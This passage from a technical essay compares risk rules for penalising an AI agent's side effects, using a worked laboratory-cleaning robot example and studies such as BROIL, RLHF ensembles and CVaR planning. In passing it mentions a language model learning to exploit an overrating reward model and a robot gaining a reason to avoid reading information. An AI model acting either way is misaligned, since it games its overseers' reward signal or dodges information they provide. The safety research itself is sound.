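When the share is below 3.8%, the dust goal fills more than half of the tail, and the penalty for careful cleaning exceeds its task reward of 22. When the share is above 32.4%, the tail includes so many unharmed goals that the penalty for quick cleaning exceeds the penalty for careful cleaning by less than 8, the difference in their task rewards.

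These limits depend on the probabilities of the two rare goals. The lower limit is 1.9 times the probability of the dust goal, and the upper limit is about four times the probability of the frozen-samples goal. If the dust goal had a probability of 6% instead of 2%, a robot with a 10% tail share would wait.

Adding goals that cleaning doesn't affect dilutes a tail average just as it dilutes the plain average. If the designer gives these goals 90% of the probability, the limits fall to 0.38% and 3.24%. If the designer still kept the share at 10%, the robot would clean quickly.

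### An adversary who can multiply probabilities

As noted earlier, choosing a tail share also means choosing how far the designer's probabilities might be wrong. Imagine an adversary who sees the robot's action and then changes the goal probabilities to make the average loss as large as possible, but who may not multiply any goal's probability by more than k. The penalty is

F(a) = max over q of Σ qᵢ · Lᵢ(a), where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ k · pᵢ and Σ qᵢ = 1.

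*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) states CVaR in this form, but for rewards, so its adversary looks for the lowest average. The adversary does best by raising the probability of the worst-affected goal to its cap, then that of the next worst, until no probability is left to assign. This is the same procedure as filling a tail that holds a 1/k share of the probability.

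With a factor of 10, the dust goal's weight can rise only to 20%, so the penalty for careful cleaning is 9.6, the same as the 10% tail average. For quick cleaning, the adversary can put 80% of the weight on the frozen-samples goal and 20% on the dust goal, so the penalty is 40.

Few designers could say what share of the goal distribution deserves attention, but they might be able to estimate the factor by which they could have underestimated a goal. Any factor between about 3 and 26 makes the robot clean carefully.

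The same multiplication applies to mistakes about losses. If the designer overestimates the dust goal's loss by 10, the average penalty for careful cleaning rises by 0.2, while the 10% tail average rises by 2. Ni and Lai study this effect in agents that learn from human comparisons, some of which an attacker has reversed. A reversed comparison does the most damage when it affects outcomes in the tail, where errors can count up to 1/s times as much as in the plain average.

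An adversary that multiplies probabilities also can't correct a probability of zero. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrates a similar weakness with uncertain events. In its experiment, agents planned routes from a fixed set of data that covered ordinary locations well but contained few observations of a hazardous one. An agent that minimised CVaR using a single estimate of the crash probability was unsafe while those observations were scarce. Another agent, which minimised CVaR over a set of plausible probabilities, avoided the dangerous short cut even before the data contained a crash.

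The laboratory's designer could likewise give the dust goal a range of probabilities. With a 10% tail share, the robot cleans carefully if the top of that range is below about 5.3% and waits if it is above that.

### Mixing the mean with something stricter

A designer can also keep the average and add some of a stricter penalty:

F(a) = w · mean loss + (1 − w) · tail average,

where w is the weight on the mean. With a 10% tail, this gives the laboratory robot the same penalties as a pure tail average with a share of 1/(10 − 9w). At w = 0.5, for example, the equivalent share is about 18%. As w rises from 0 to 1, the equivalent share rises from 10% to 100%, so the robot never waits, and it changes from careful to quick cleaning at about 0.77.

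The two rules don't always match like this. If quick cleaning also caused the bench user a loss of 1, the 10% tail average would stay at 40, because the bench goal is outside the tail, but the mixture would rise by 0.6w. The mixture gives every goal some weight, which is useful when an action causes many small losses.

Replacing the tail average with the maximum gives

F(a) = w · mean loss + (1 − w) · largest loss.

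Both ways of cleaning have a largest loss of 40, so the second term lowers both scores equally and only the mean penalises them differently. That difference favours careful cleaning by at most 1.24, while quick cleaning earns 8 more in task reward. Quick cleaning therefore always beats careful cleaning, and it also beats waiting once w exceeds about 0.28. Changing the penalty weight hardly helps, because even with the best weight, the robot cleans carefully only if the maximum makes up less than about 1.6% of the mixture.

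This mixture lets an adversary move a fixed amount of probability onto one goal. At w = 0.9, the dust goal's probability rises from 2% to 11.8%. If the designer had given that goal a probability of one in a million, it would still rise to about 10%, whereas an adversary who could multiply a goal's probability by at most 10 could raise it only to one in 100,000.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CVaR as a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the sorted losses in which larger losses never get less weight than smaller ones. Both mixtures fit this description, but they differ in where they put the extra weight. In the laboratory, some of it has to fall on the frozen-samples goal under quick cleaning, but it must not all fall on the dust goal under careful cleaning.

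### Exponential weighting

The exponential penalty has no tail boundary. Its formula is

F(a) = (1/t) · log Σ pᵢ · exp(t · Lᵢ(a)).

The exponential function makes large losses count disproportionately, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of loss. The penalty is close to the average when t is close to zero and close to the maximum when t is very large.

| t | Penalty, quick | Penalty, careful | Score, quick | Score, careful | The robot … |
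|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 25.2 | 19.1 | cleans quickly |
| 0.1 | 18.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 13.7 | cleans carefully |
| 0.21 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | cleans quickly |
| 1 | 37.7 | 36.1 | −7.7 | −14.1 | waits |

The third row is surprising because a designer who raises t from 0.1 to 0.21 to make the robot more cautious gets one that thaws the samples again. As t grows, both penalties approach 40, and the difference between them shrinks to about 1.6/t. Once the difference is below 8, quick cleaning scores better than the other way of cleaning, and for a short range of t it still beats waiting. The rule has begun to behave like the maximum, which gives both ways of cleaning the same penalty.

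The setting of t also depends on the units. At t = 0.1, doubling every loss from quick cleaning roughly triples its penalty, from 18.5 to 57.0. The rule therefore isn't coherent, and a designer who measures losses in different units also has to change t.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for training language models from human feedback. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then train the language model to score well on it. Since a reward model can be wrong, the paper replaces its single score with a probability distribution over possible scores. An imagined adversary may then choose any other distribution, but incurs a penalty that grows with its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. If changes are penalized very heavily, the adversary leaves the probabilities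 alone and the result is the mean, whereas with no penalty the adversary puts all the probability on the worst possible score.

In the laboratory at t = 0.1, when the robot cleans carefully, this adversary raises the probability of the dust goal from 2% to about 48%. This raises the average loss to about 20.1, and subtracting about 11.8 for the change in probability leaves the penalty of 8.3.

Hahami and colleagues also show that a common shortcut, the mean adjusted by a multiple of the variance, is exact when the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, but the laboratory's losses aren't normally distributed. At t = 0.1, the shortcut gives penalties of 11.2 for quick cleaning and 4.2 for careful cleaning, so the robot cleans quickly. At t = 1, the penalty for quick cleaning would be 76, although no goal loses more than 40. Hahami and colleagues point out the same fault in an example with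 ten reward models, where the shortcut gives a lower reward than any of the models does.

Heitzig and Potham arrive at exponential weighting by setting axioms for how to combine uncertain futures. One axiom is that the ranking of options shouldn't change if every goal becomes less attainable by the same proportion. The axioms allow only a plain average or exponential formulas, and Heitzig and Potham choose the exponential version that discourages uncertainty. To combine one person's possible goals, however, they use the sum of squares described earlier, which favours goals that are already likely to succeed. Their robot is therefore cautious when it is uncertain what will happen, but not when it is uncertain which goal the person has.

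### Leaving out improbable goals

The cut-off rule keeps the maximum but applies it to a shorter list:

F(a) = max Lᵢ(a), taken over goals with pᵢ ≥ c.

With a cut-off of 5%, the dust goal drops out and the robot cleans carefully, with a score of 20. If the designer raises the cut-off above 8%, the frozen-samples goal also drops out, and the robot cleans quickly.

A cut-off resembles a common practice in robust planning. Planners who don't know exactly how their environment works often prepare for the worst case within a set of possibilities that very probably contains the truth, as Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) explain in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*.

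The rule permits any amount of harm to a goal below the cut-off in exchange for any gain. Suppose the robot could also clean around the dust, for a task reward of 21 and a loss of 2 to every goal. This would score 19 under the 5% cut-off, and the robot would destroy the dust to gain one more unit of task reward. Under the 10% tail average, cleaning around the dust would score 19 and careful cleaning 12.4, so the robot would spare the dust. The tail average limits an improbable goal's influence on the robot but still gives the robot a reason to avoid needless damage.

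The rule also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If "use frozen samples" is split into "use frozen blood" and "use frozen tissue", each with a probability of 4%, both fall below a 5% cut-off and the robot unplugs the freezer. The split changes neither the tail average nor the 95% quantile, because both add up the probabilities of goals with the same loss. With a hundred equally probable goals, a 2% cut-off would remove every goal and leave the robot with no penalty.

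### Setting a maximum loss for each goal

The last rule replaces the penalty with limits. The agent maximises its task reward r(a), but only among actions that satisfy

Lᵢ(a) ≤ dᵢ for every goal i,

where dᵢ is the largest loss the designer allows for goal i.

If every goal has the same limit, the dust goal rules out careful cleaning at any limit below 40. A limit of 40 also allows quick cleaning, which the robot chooses because it earns more. Separate limits can give a better result. For example, a limit of 5 for the bench, sink and frozen-samples goals and 40 for the dust goal allows careful cleaning but not quick cleaning. The designer doesn't need probabilities to set these limits, but has to decide that the dust deserves less protection than the samples.

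Harm below the limits carries no penalty. With these numbers, to gain even a tenth of a unit of task reward, the robot would make things worse by 5 for everyone who wants the bench, the sink or the samples.

A designer can instead limit a combined loss. If the limit applies to the expected loss, the robot cleans carefully only when the limit is between 2.76 and 4. If it applies to the 10% tail average, the robot cleans carefully at any limit from 9.6 to just under 40. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses accidents in the second way, by training agents to keep the tail average of their safety costs within a limit.

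Hard limits can also be impossible to meet, a danger Heitzig and Potham mention for a rule that people's power must never fall. The laboratory robot can always meet its limits by waiting, because waiting is its baseline. If losses were measured from the starting state instead, some goals could become harder to reach whatever the robot did, as with the sushi on the moving belt.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that planning under limits and planning for the worst-case reward are special cases of one mathematical problem. A hard limit is a worst case over penalty weights, which are chosen by another imaginary adversary. After seeing the action, this adversary sets a separate weight for each goal and multiplies it by that goal's loss minus the limit. If the action respects every limit, the adversary can do no better than set all the weights to zero. If the action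 breaks a limit, the adversary can make the penalty as large as it likes by raising that goal's weight.

### BROIL

The mixture of mean and tail average has a longer record in experiments than most of these rules, though its developers built it for a different kind of uncertainty. In 2020, Brown and colleagues introduced Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL, for an agent that doesn't know its own task reward. Earlier methods for learning rewards from demonstrations usually planned either for the average of the possible reward functions or for the worst one. BROIL maximises

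w · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − w) · CVaR[ψ(π, R)],

where ψ(π, R) is how well the policy π performs if R is the true reward function, and the CVaR term averages the lowest values.

Brown and colleagues define performance, ψ, in two ways. The absolute version is the policy's value under R. The baseline-relative version subtracts the value of the demonstrator's behaviour under R. A reward function under which everyone does badly lowers the absolute version, but it lowers the relative version only if the agent does worse than the demonstrator.

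They find the best policy with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The main unknowns are the numbers u(s, a), which record how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a policy under one reward function is then Σ u(s, a) · R(s, a). The constraints keep visits to each state consistent with how the agent starts and moves. The CVaR term comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, which adds the threshold as another unknown. Dividing each u(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities. Solving the programme for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

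The first experiment by Brown and colleagues concerned a factory whose machines age through four stages. At each stage, the agent could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. The experiment used 2,000 sampled reward functions and a 1% tail. The agent never replaced parts when all the weight was on the mean. When all the weight was on the tail, it sometimes replaced them at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. Intermediate weights improved performance in the tail a lot while lowering average performance a little.

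The second experiment used a small grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration suggested that white was better than red, but left open how bad red was and what to do in one corner of the grid. With all the weight on the mean, the agent took a shortcut through red cells. With all the weight on a 5% tail, the route depended on whether performance was absolute or relative to a baseline. The baseline-relative version avoided red, but the absolute version still crossed one red cell, because white cells probably carried a penalty too and a detour meant crossing more of them.

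Brown and colleagues also ran an earlier worst-case method on this grid. It assumes a reward function that penalizes whatever the agent does most differently from the demonstrator, even if the demonstration makes that function implausible. BROIL gives little weight to reward functions that have little probability.

Both experiments were small, as reviewers noted when Brown and colleagues submitted the work to the NeurIPS conference. Two reviewers also asked what would happen if the distribution over reward functions was wrong, and one wasn't convinced that CVaR was the best way to adjust caution.

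### BROIL with policy gradients

The linear programme needs a list of every state and a complete description of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* with PG-BROIL, a policy-gradient method. Such methods let an agent act, measure the results, and adjust its policy in small steps towards behaviour that earned more reward. PG-BROIL evaluates the same behaviour under every possible reward function and gives extra weight to those under which the current policy does worst.

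In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target and could cross a grey region to get there. Crossing had a value of 40 or 50 with a total probability of 70% and −500 with a probability of 5%, for an average of +5. The robot drove straight through when the mean had a high weight, and took a longer route that avoided nearly all of the region when the weight was low. Training became unstable when the mean's weight, w, was close to zero. The policy trained at w = 0 had worse average and tail performance than the one trained at w = 0.2.

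The more informative tests compared PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX, which infers a distribution over reward functions from people's preferences between demonstrations and then optimises the average. PG-BROIL used the same inference method, so the two differed mainly in how they combined the reward functions. In one test, a robot learned from only three comparisons that it should collect rubbish and stay out of a border area. With PG-BROIL it collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the border area, while with Bayesian REX it collected 1.6 and spent 1.2 steps there. The average reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white central area as for collecting rubbish, so optimising it gave the robot little incentive to collect. PG-BROIL's more cautious rule made the robot more active because many of the possible reward functions gave no reward for merely staying in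 the centre.

In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the demonstrations never showed it entering a certain region. Bayesian REX spent 13.5 steps per episode in that region and PG-BROIL spent 1.7, while both spent a similar number of steps at the target. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7.

These differences probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. For the rubbish and boxing tests, Javed and colleagues report results for the weight on the mean that worked best, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. The best weights for the two tests were far apart, at 0.8 and 0.3. The arm and boxing results come from three training runs each. Javed and colleagues also tried exponential weighting in place of CVaR and got similar results.

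### Later work on uncertain rewards

Ruan and colleagues replaced the tail average in BROIL's mixture with a quantile and added an adversary who can shift the reward distribution by a limited distance. They proved that, for the quantile part, planning against this adversary is the same as using a stricter quantile of the original distribution. In their simulations, their method did better than BROIL on both the mean and the quantile, although BROIL wasn't designed to optimise a quantile. In the laboratory, mixing the mean with the 95% quantile makes the robot clean carefully until the mean's weight reaches about 0.82. But the quantile part still doesn't account for how bad the losses beyond the quantile are.

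The same choice then came up for language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With the mean, a single model that overrates an answer raises its score, and the language model can learn to exploit this. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the answer. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) combines different objectives using a similar list of rules, plus a softened minimum and a low quantile. It notes that the plain minimum can make a model too cautious.

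Hahami and colleagues report that the minimum can do worse than the mean when there are few reward models or when the models tend to make the same mistakes. They say this is because the minimum discards every score except the lowest. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still takes the lowest reward across an ensemble.

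### From the agent's own reward to other people's goals

BROIL and the methods that followed it deal with uncertainty about the agent's own task. The laboratory robot knows its task reward but is uncertain about what the next user wants. The formulas still apply, because a known task reward is the same under every possible goal. The robot-arm experiment is the closest parallel, since Javed and colleagues suggest thinking of the arm's uncertain region as part of a table where it might break something.

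The probabilities come from a different source, though, because a demonstration is evidence only of what the demonstrator wants. Watching someone clean the laboratory shows how that person likes it cleaned, but gives little evidence about whether the next user needs the freezer. The reviewers' question about wrong distributions therefore matters even more for bystanders.

The absolute version of BROIL also has no baseline. If a hopeless goal, such as using the missing microscope, had a probability of 10%, it could fill a 10% tail by itself and keep the harm to the samples out of it. The baseline-relative version avoids this, but its mean counts gains as well as losses, so a benefit to the bench user could offset some of the harm to the samples.

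When an agent is uncertain about one person's reward, caution protects the same person who gives up some average performance. In the laboratory, however, whoever ordered the cleaning gives up task reward to protect a stranger's samples. The weight on the tail therefore determines how much one person should give up for another, which no experiment with a single uncertain reward can settle.

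## How hard are these rules to estimate and to plan with?

The laboratory has four possible goals with known probabilities, so the designer can calculate every penalty exactly. Most environments have too many goals to list. Relative reachability requires measuring how hard it is to get from each state to every other, and Turner and colleagues point out that the computation grows with the square of the number of states. The game in which they tested their method has billions of states. Designers therefore usually draw a sample of goals and apply the rule to the sample.

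### Estimating a penalty from sampled goals

Suppose the designer draws 100 goals at random from the laboratory's distribution. The dust goal has a probability of 2%, so it turns up twice on average, but about 13% of such samples don't include it. With one of those samples, the worst-case penalty leads the robot to clean carefully when it should wait.

The sampled maximum also depends on how many goals the designer draws. The dust goal appears in about 33% of 20-goal samples and 98% of 200-goal samples, so a designer who draws more goals to get a more accurate penalty tends to get a more timid robot. Estimates under the other rules converge as the sample grows, but the maximum keeps rising until the sample contains the worst-affected goal, which may take millions of draws.

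The table shows how often the robot makes the same choice from a random sample as it would with the true probabilities.

| Rule | Correct choice | 20 goals | 100 goals | 200 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | clean quickly | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Tail average, 10% share | clean carefully | 76% | 97% | over 99% |
| Quantile, 95% | clean carefully | 55% | 93% | 99% |
| Worst case | wait | 33% | 87% | 98% |

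The average does well here partly because quick cleaning wins by a wide margin under that rule. Its estimates are also more precise. With 100 goals, the estimate of the average penalty for careful cleaning is typically off by about 0.5, and that of the 10% tail average by about 5. Both errors arise because the number of dust goals varies from sample to sample, but each dust goal counts ten times as much in the tail average. The designer would need 10,000 goals to estimate the tail average as precisely as the plain average with 100. A 5% tail average would use only five of the 100 goals.

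Evaluations of trained agents have the same problem. Hou, Chen and Rui (*BCPPO*, 2026) tested each agent on 20 episodes and reported the average cost of the worst 5%. As they acknowledge, that is one episode, so the average is the largest cost observed.

Some methods get more out of a sample. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, run a small pilot to find which parts of a process affect the tail most, then focus the remaining tests on those parts. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a curve to the largest costs and use it to estimate even rarer ones. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that this curve-fitting makes agents too cautious. A designer might be able to use a fitted curve to estimate how large an unseen loss could be, but not to identify which goal was missing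 from the sample.

### One random goal in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues found in their 2020 experiments that a single random goal can be enough. They tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns did not affect its reward, so the researchers measured side effects by the damage to them.

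The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different states, then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing that ability.

The agent trained with a one-goal penalty caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% as many side effects on the four tasks as an agent trained without a penalty. It also earned 11% more reward on the second of these tasks, but less on the third. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because the attainable values of different goals rise and fall together, as they had conjectured earlier.

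With one goal, the average, the maximum, the quantile and the tail average are all equal, so this success can't help a designer choose between them. It also depends on harm being widespread. If the laboratory's designer drew a single goal, it would be the bench or the sink goal 90% of the time. Quick cleaning harms neither goal, so in those cases the robot would let the samples thaw under every rule.

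The SafeLife agent earned less reward as goals were added to its penalty. Its reward was 30.9 with one goal, 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight, compared with 31.4 for an agent without a penalty. The penalty was an average over the goals, so the drop can't be explained by a maximum that rises as goals are added. The result surprised Turner and colleagues, because extra goals had reduced side effects in their earlier, smaller environments without hurting performance. The goals in this comparison apparently all came from the same one-number summary of the grid, so it is a weak test of what a more varied sample would do. Adding goals also requires more computation, since the agent has to learn a separate value function for each.

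### Why the quantile is hard to optimise

A designer with a good sample still has to find the best policy. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies a quantile rule, under which the agent maximises the performance it can guarantee with a chosen probability. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports the paper's finding that, for general distributions over rewards, finding the best policy under this rule is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size.

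The difficulty is in choosing which goals to ignore. With 100 equally probable goals, a 95% quantile ignores the five largest losses, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five goals. With 200 goals and ten to ignore, there are about 22 quadrillion. Once the designer has chosen which goals to ignore, minimising the largest loss among the rest is easy.

Improving a policy in small steps doesn't reliably find the best one, because a blend of two good policies can be worse than either. Under the 91% quantile discussed earlier, the laboratory robot gets no penalty if it only unplugs the freezer or only removes the dust. If it tosses a coin to decide which to do, the samples and dust goals each lose 20 on average, and the penalty is 20.

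With the tail average, the penalty for a blend of two policies is never higher than the same blend of their penalties. A planner can therefore improve a policy step by step without getting stuck, and with a finite list of goals the problem becomes a linear programme, as in BROIL. The quantile is also manageable if the uncertain rewards are normally distributed, because it is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. However, the laboratory's losses aren't normally distributed.

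When the uncertainty is about chance events, the quantile can be easier to plan with than the tail average. A planner can work out the quantile of an agent's total reward step by step if it keeps track of the quantile level, a fact that Luo and Delage (2026) use in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. Optimising the tail average at each step separately doesn't optimise the tail average of the total reward.

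### A rule that reverses its own plan

Suppose the robot can read a note on the laboratory door, before it starts, saying whether the next user is in the bench-and-sink or the samples-and-dust group. The robot can now plan a different action for each group. Its task reward then depends on the goal too, so the designer applies the 10% tail average to the whole score, the task reward minus the loss.

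If the note announces the bench-and-sink group, the robot will clean quickly and score 30. The table shows its options if the note announces the other group.

| Action | Score, samples | Score, dust | Tail score before reading | Tail score after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean carefully | 20 | −18 | 12.4 | −18 |
| Clean quickly | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before reading the note, the robot plans to clean carefully. The worst 10% of the distribution consists of the samples and dust goals in their original proportions, so the tail score is 0.8 · 20 + 0.2 · (−18) = 12.4. If the robot then reads that the goal is in this group, the samples goal has an 80% probability and the dust goal 20%. The worst 10% is now all dust, so careful cleaning scores −18 and the robot waits, even though its original plan already accounted for this possibility.

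The average rule makes the same choice before and after the note. After the note, careful cleaning has an average score of 12.4, waiting has 0 and quick cleaning has −10. Before the note, each of these scores counts for a tenth as much in the overall average, so their order doesn't change. The worst-case rule also makes the same choice both times, which is to wait.

Reading the note lowers the robot's score under the tail rule. Without the note, the robot cleans carefully for every user and has a tail score of 12.4. If it reads the note and applies the rule again, it waits whenever the user belongs to the samples-and-dust group, and its tail score, calculated before it reads the note, is 0. A robot that foresaw this would have a reason not to read the note.

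Economists and engineers call this time inconsistency. The usual condition for avoiding it, given in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015), is that if one option is less risky than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it should count as less risky today. The tail average breaks this condition because the plan that waits for the samples-and-dust group is at least as good as the plan that cleans carefully for that group after either message, but worse before the message arrives.

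*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) discusses the problem for agents that are uncertain about their model of the world and learn as they act. It cites earlier work showing that only the expectation and maximum-type rules for combining risks can be broken down into stages the way ordinary planning requires.

### Keeping the plan or changing the rule

*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two main remedies. One is precommitment, in which the agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it. The laboratory robot would clean carefully after reading the note, although it would wait if it applied its rule again at that point.

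To keep to its plan, an agent has to remember something about the past. It can keep a running total of its reward, but planners then have to work out a policy for every possible total. It can instead keep track of the tail share. In the laboratory, the share would rise from 10% to 100% when the note identified the samples-and-dust group, because that group was the whole original tail. Averaging over the group gives 12.4 for careful cleaning, so the agent would keep to its plan.

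Tracking the tail share looked more practical because a share always lies between 0 and 1. A widely used planning algorithm from 2015 was based on this approach, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proved that the algorithm can miss the best policy, however finely the planner divides the range of shares. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found that the calculation can overstate a policy's performance in the tail. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting share, and recommended training a separate policy for each level of caution. A designer who changed the tail share from 10% to 5% would then have to train the robot again.

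The other remedy, used by Lin and colleagues, is to score each stage by taking the tail average of the next stage's tail scores. The laboratory robot would first work out that it will wait if the note announces samples or dust, and would plan for that from the start. It would avoid contradicting itself, but only by giving up the plan that scored 12.4. The penalty is also harder to interpret, because a tail average of tail averages doesn't describe the worst 10% of anything the designer can identify.

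This remedy also requires a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues show that an exact solution needs a set of functions that grows exponentially with the number of stages, so they use an approximation that keeps the number of functions constant. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) derives error bounds for planning from samples. Each further step multiplies these bounds by one over the tail share, which is ten for a 10% share. Because the bounds shrink only with the square root of the sample size, each extra step at that share needs about a hundred times as many samples for the same guarantee. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bounds.

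### Training agents on tail risk in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made tail averages easier to train with, but nearly all of it deals with random outcomes, such as whether a robot hits an obstacle. In the standard method, an agent makes many attempts and learns only from the worst ones, so with a 5% tail it discards 95% of its experience, including its best attempts.

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every attempt but cut off any reward above a cap. They prove that this leads to the same best policy if the cap equals the 5% quantile under that policy, and their algorithm estimates this value during training. In one test, an agent could reach its target by a long, safe route or by a shorter one where, 20% of the time, a guard imposed a large penalty. With capping, the agent learned the safe route in all six runs. With a stronger version of the standard method,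 it learned that route in two of six runs, and with the plain version it never reached the target. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the plain version learned to bet nothing, although a better policy existed even for a cautious player.

Lee and colleagues make the problem easier by applying the tail average to the rewards of single steps. Once they fix the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward, so existing algorithms can solve it. This method doesn't directly apply to uncertain goals, where the tail consists of the goals with the largest total losses, not the worst individual steps.

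Agents are also still far from controlling the cost of their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms that try to keep the average cost of an episode within a budget. On three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On a task with many hazards, stricter constraints, including some aimed at the worst episodes, drove the agents' reward towards zero, yet those episodes still cost more than five times the budget.

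Tetteh and Fleming then trained a controller that penalises the tail average. It kept the tail within budget in every run on three of four locomotion tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. Penalising the tail average may not explain the successes, because a penalty on average cost also kept the tail within budget on the two locomotion tasks where they tried it. They suggest that an agent can control the tail only if it can reliably find behaviour that is both safe and well rewarded. Their estimates use only the worst ten of 100 episodes.

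A low average doesn't always conceal high values in the tail. Of the 175 agents that Hou and colleagues trained, 18 met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. Most combinations of method and task never produced such an agent.

Uncertainty about goals makes some of this easier and some of it harder. A designer with a list of goals can score every attempt under all of them, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a rare event to learn how much harm it would do. But harm to other people's goals can be harder to detect than a crash, because a robot that thaws someone's samples may never find out that anyone wanted them. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* comes closer to the laboratory's problem, because its agent protects itself against its own lack of knowledge. However, that agent is uncertain about how dangerous a location is rather than what other people want.

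## Does it help to minimise regret, or to ask before acting?

Under the worst-case rule the laboratory robot waits, because either way of cleaning would ruin the dust. If the next user turns out to want only the bench, the robot has given up 30 units of task reward for nothing, and the worst-case rule ignores that cost. Regret includes it. For a given goal, an action's regret is the gap between its score and the score of the best available action for that goal. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, so the robot minimises

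max over i of [ max over b of scoreᵢ(b) − scoreᵢ(a) ],

where scoreᵢ(a) = r(a) − λ · Lᵢ(a) is the score of action a if goal i is the true one, and b runs through all the available actions.

| Goal | Score, quick | Score, careful | Score, wait | Regret, quick | Regret, careful | Regret, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| use the bench | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| use the sink | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
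| use frozen samples | −10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| study the dust | −10 | −18 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | | | | **30** | **18** | **30** |

The robot cleans carefully. Waiting is still the best action for the dust goal, but it now has a regret of 30 for the bench and sink goals. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) calls the minimax-regret choice "uniformly nearest to optimal". Here, careful cleaning is at most 18 below the best the robot could have done, whatever the true goal is.

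Minimising the maximum regret, like the worst-case rule, needs no probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that if the designer does have probabilities, minimising expected regret is the same as minimising expected cost, because the best score for each goal doesn't depend on what the robot does. Using regret instead of cost can change the robot's choice only when the designer minimises the maximum or gives extra weight to the largest regrets.

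Minimising the largest regret also works when the solvent is available. At a penalty weight of 0.7, where the worst-case rule made the robot flood the room, the largest regrets are 27 for the solvent, 18.6 for quick cleaning, 9.4 for careful cleaning and 30 for waiting. The robot therefore chooses careful cleaning, which has the smallest. Without the solvent, it cleans carefully at any weight between about 0.44 and 1.3.

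### Regret on a long list of goals

A single extreme goal can still stop the robot. If disturbed dust had a loss of 70 instead of 40, the largest regrets would be 40 for quick cleaning, 48 for careful cleaning and 30 for waiting. The robot would wait even if the probability of the dust goal were one in a million.

A list of every reachable state causes the same problem as before. Suppose each way of cleaning makes the exact state the other would have left unreachable, and every unreachable state is a loss of 40. For the goal of reaching the state that quick cleaning leaves, careful cleaning scores −18 and quick cleaning scores 30, so careful cleaning has a regret of 48. By the same reasoning, quick cleaning has a regret of 32 and waiting has a regret of 30, so the robot waits. At a penalty weight of 0.9, the regrets are 28 for quick cleaning, 44 for careful cleaning and 30 for waiting, so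 the robot cleans quickly. In both cases, quick cleaning has less regret than careful cleaning because its task reward is higher, regardless of what it destroys. Minimax regret changes the penalty weight at which the robot stops working, but it can't rank harms that the list treats as equal.

### An option nobody picks

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the robot's choice even if the robot doesn't take that option. Suppose the robot could also cover the floor with plastic sheeting and pile all the loose equipment on the bench and in the sink. This earns a task reward of 21 and doesn't harm the sample and dust goals, but the bench and sink goals lose 40 each. The option therefore scores 21 for the sample and dust goals and −19 for the bench and sink goals.

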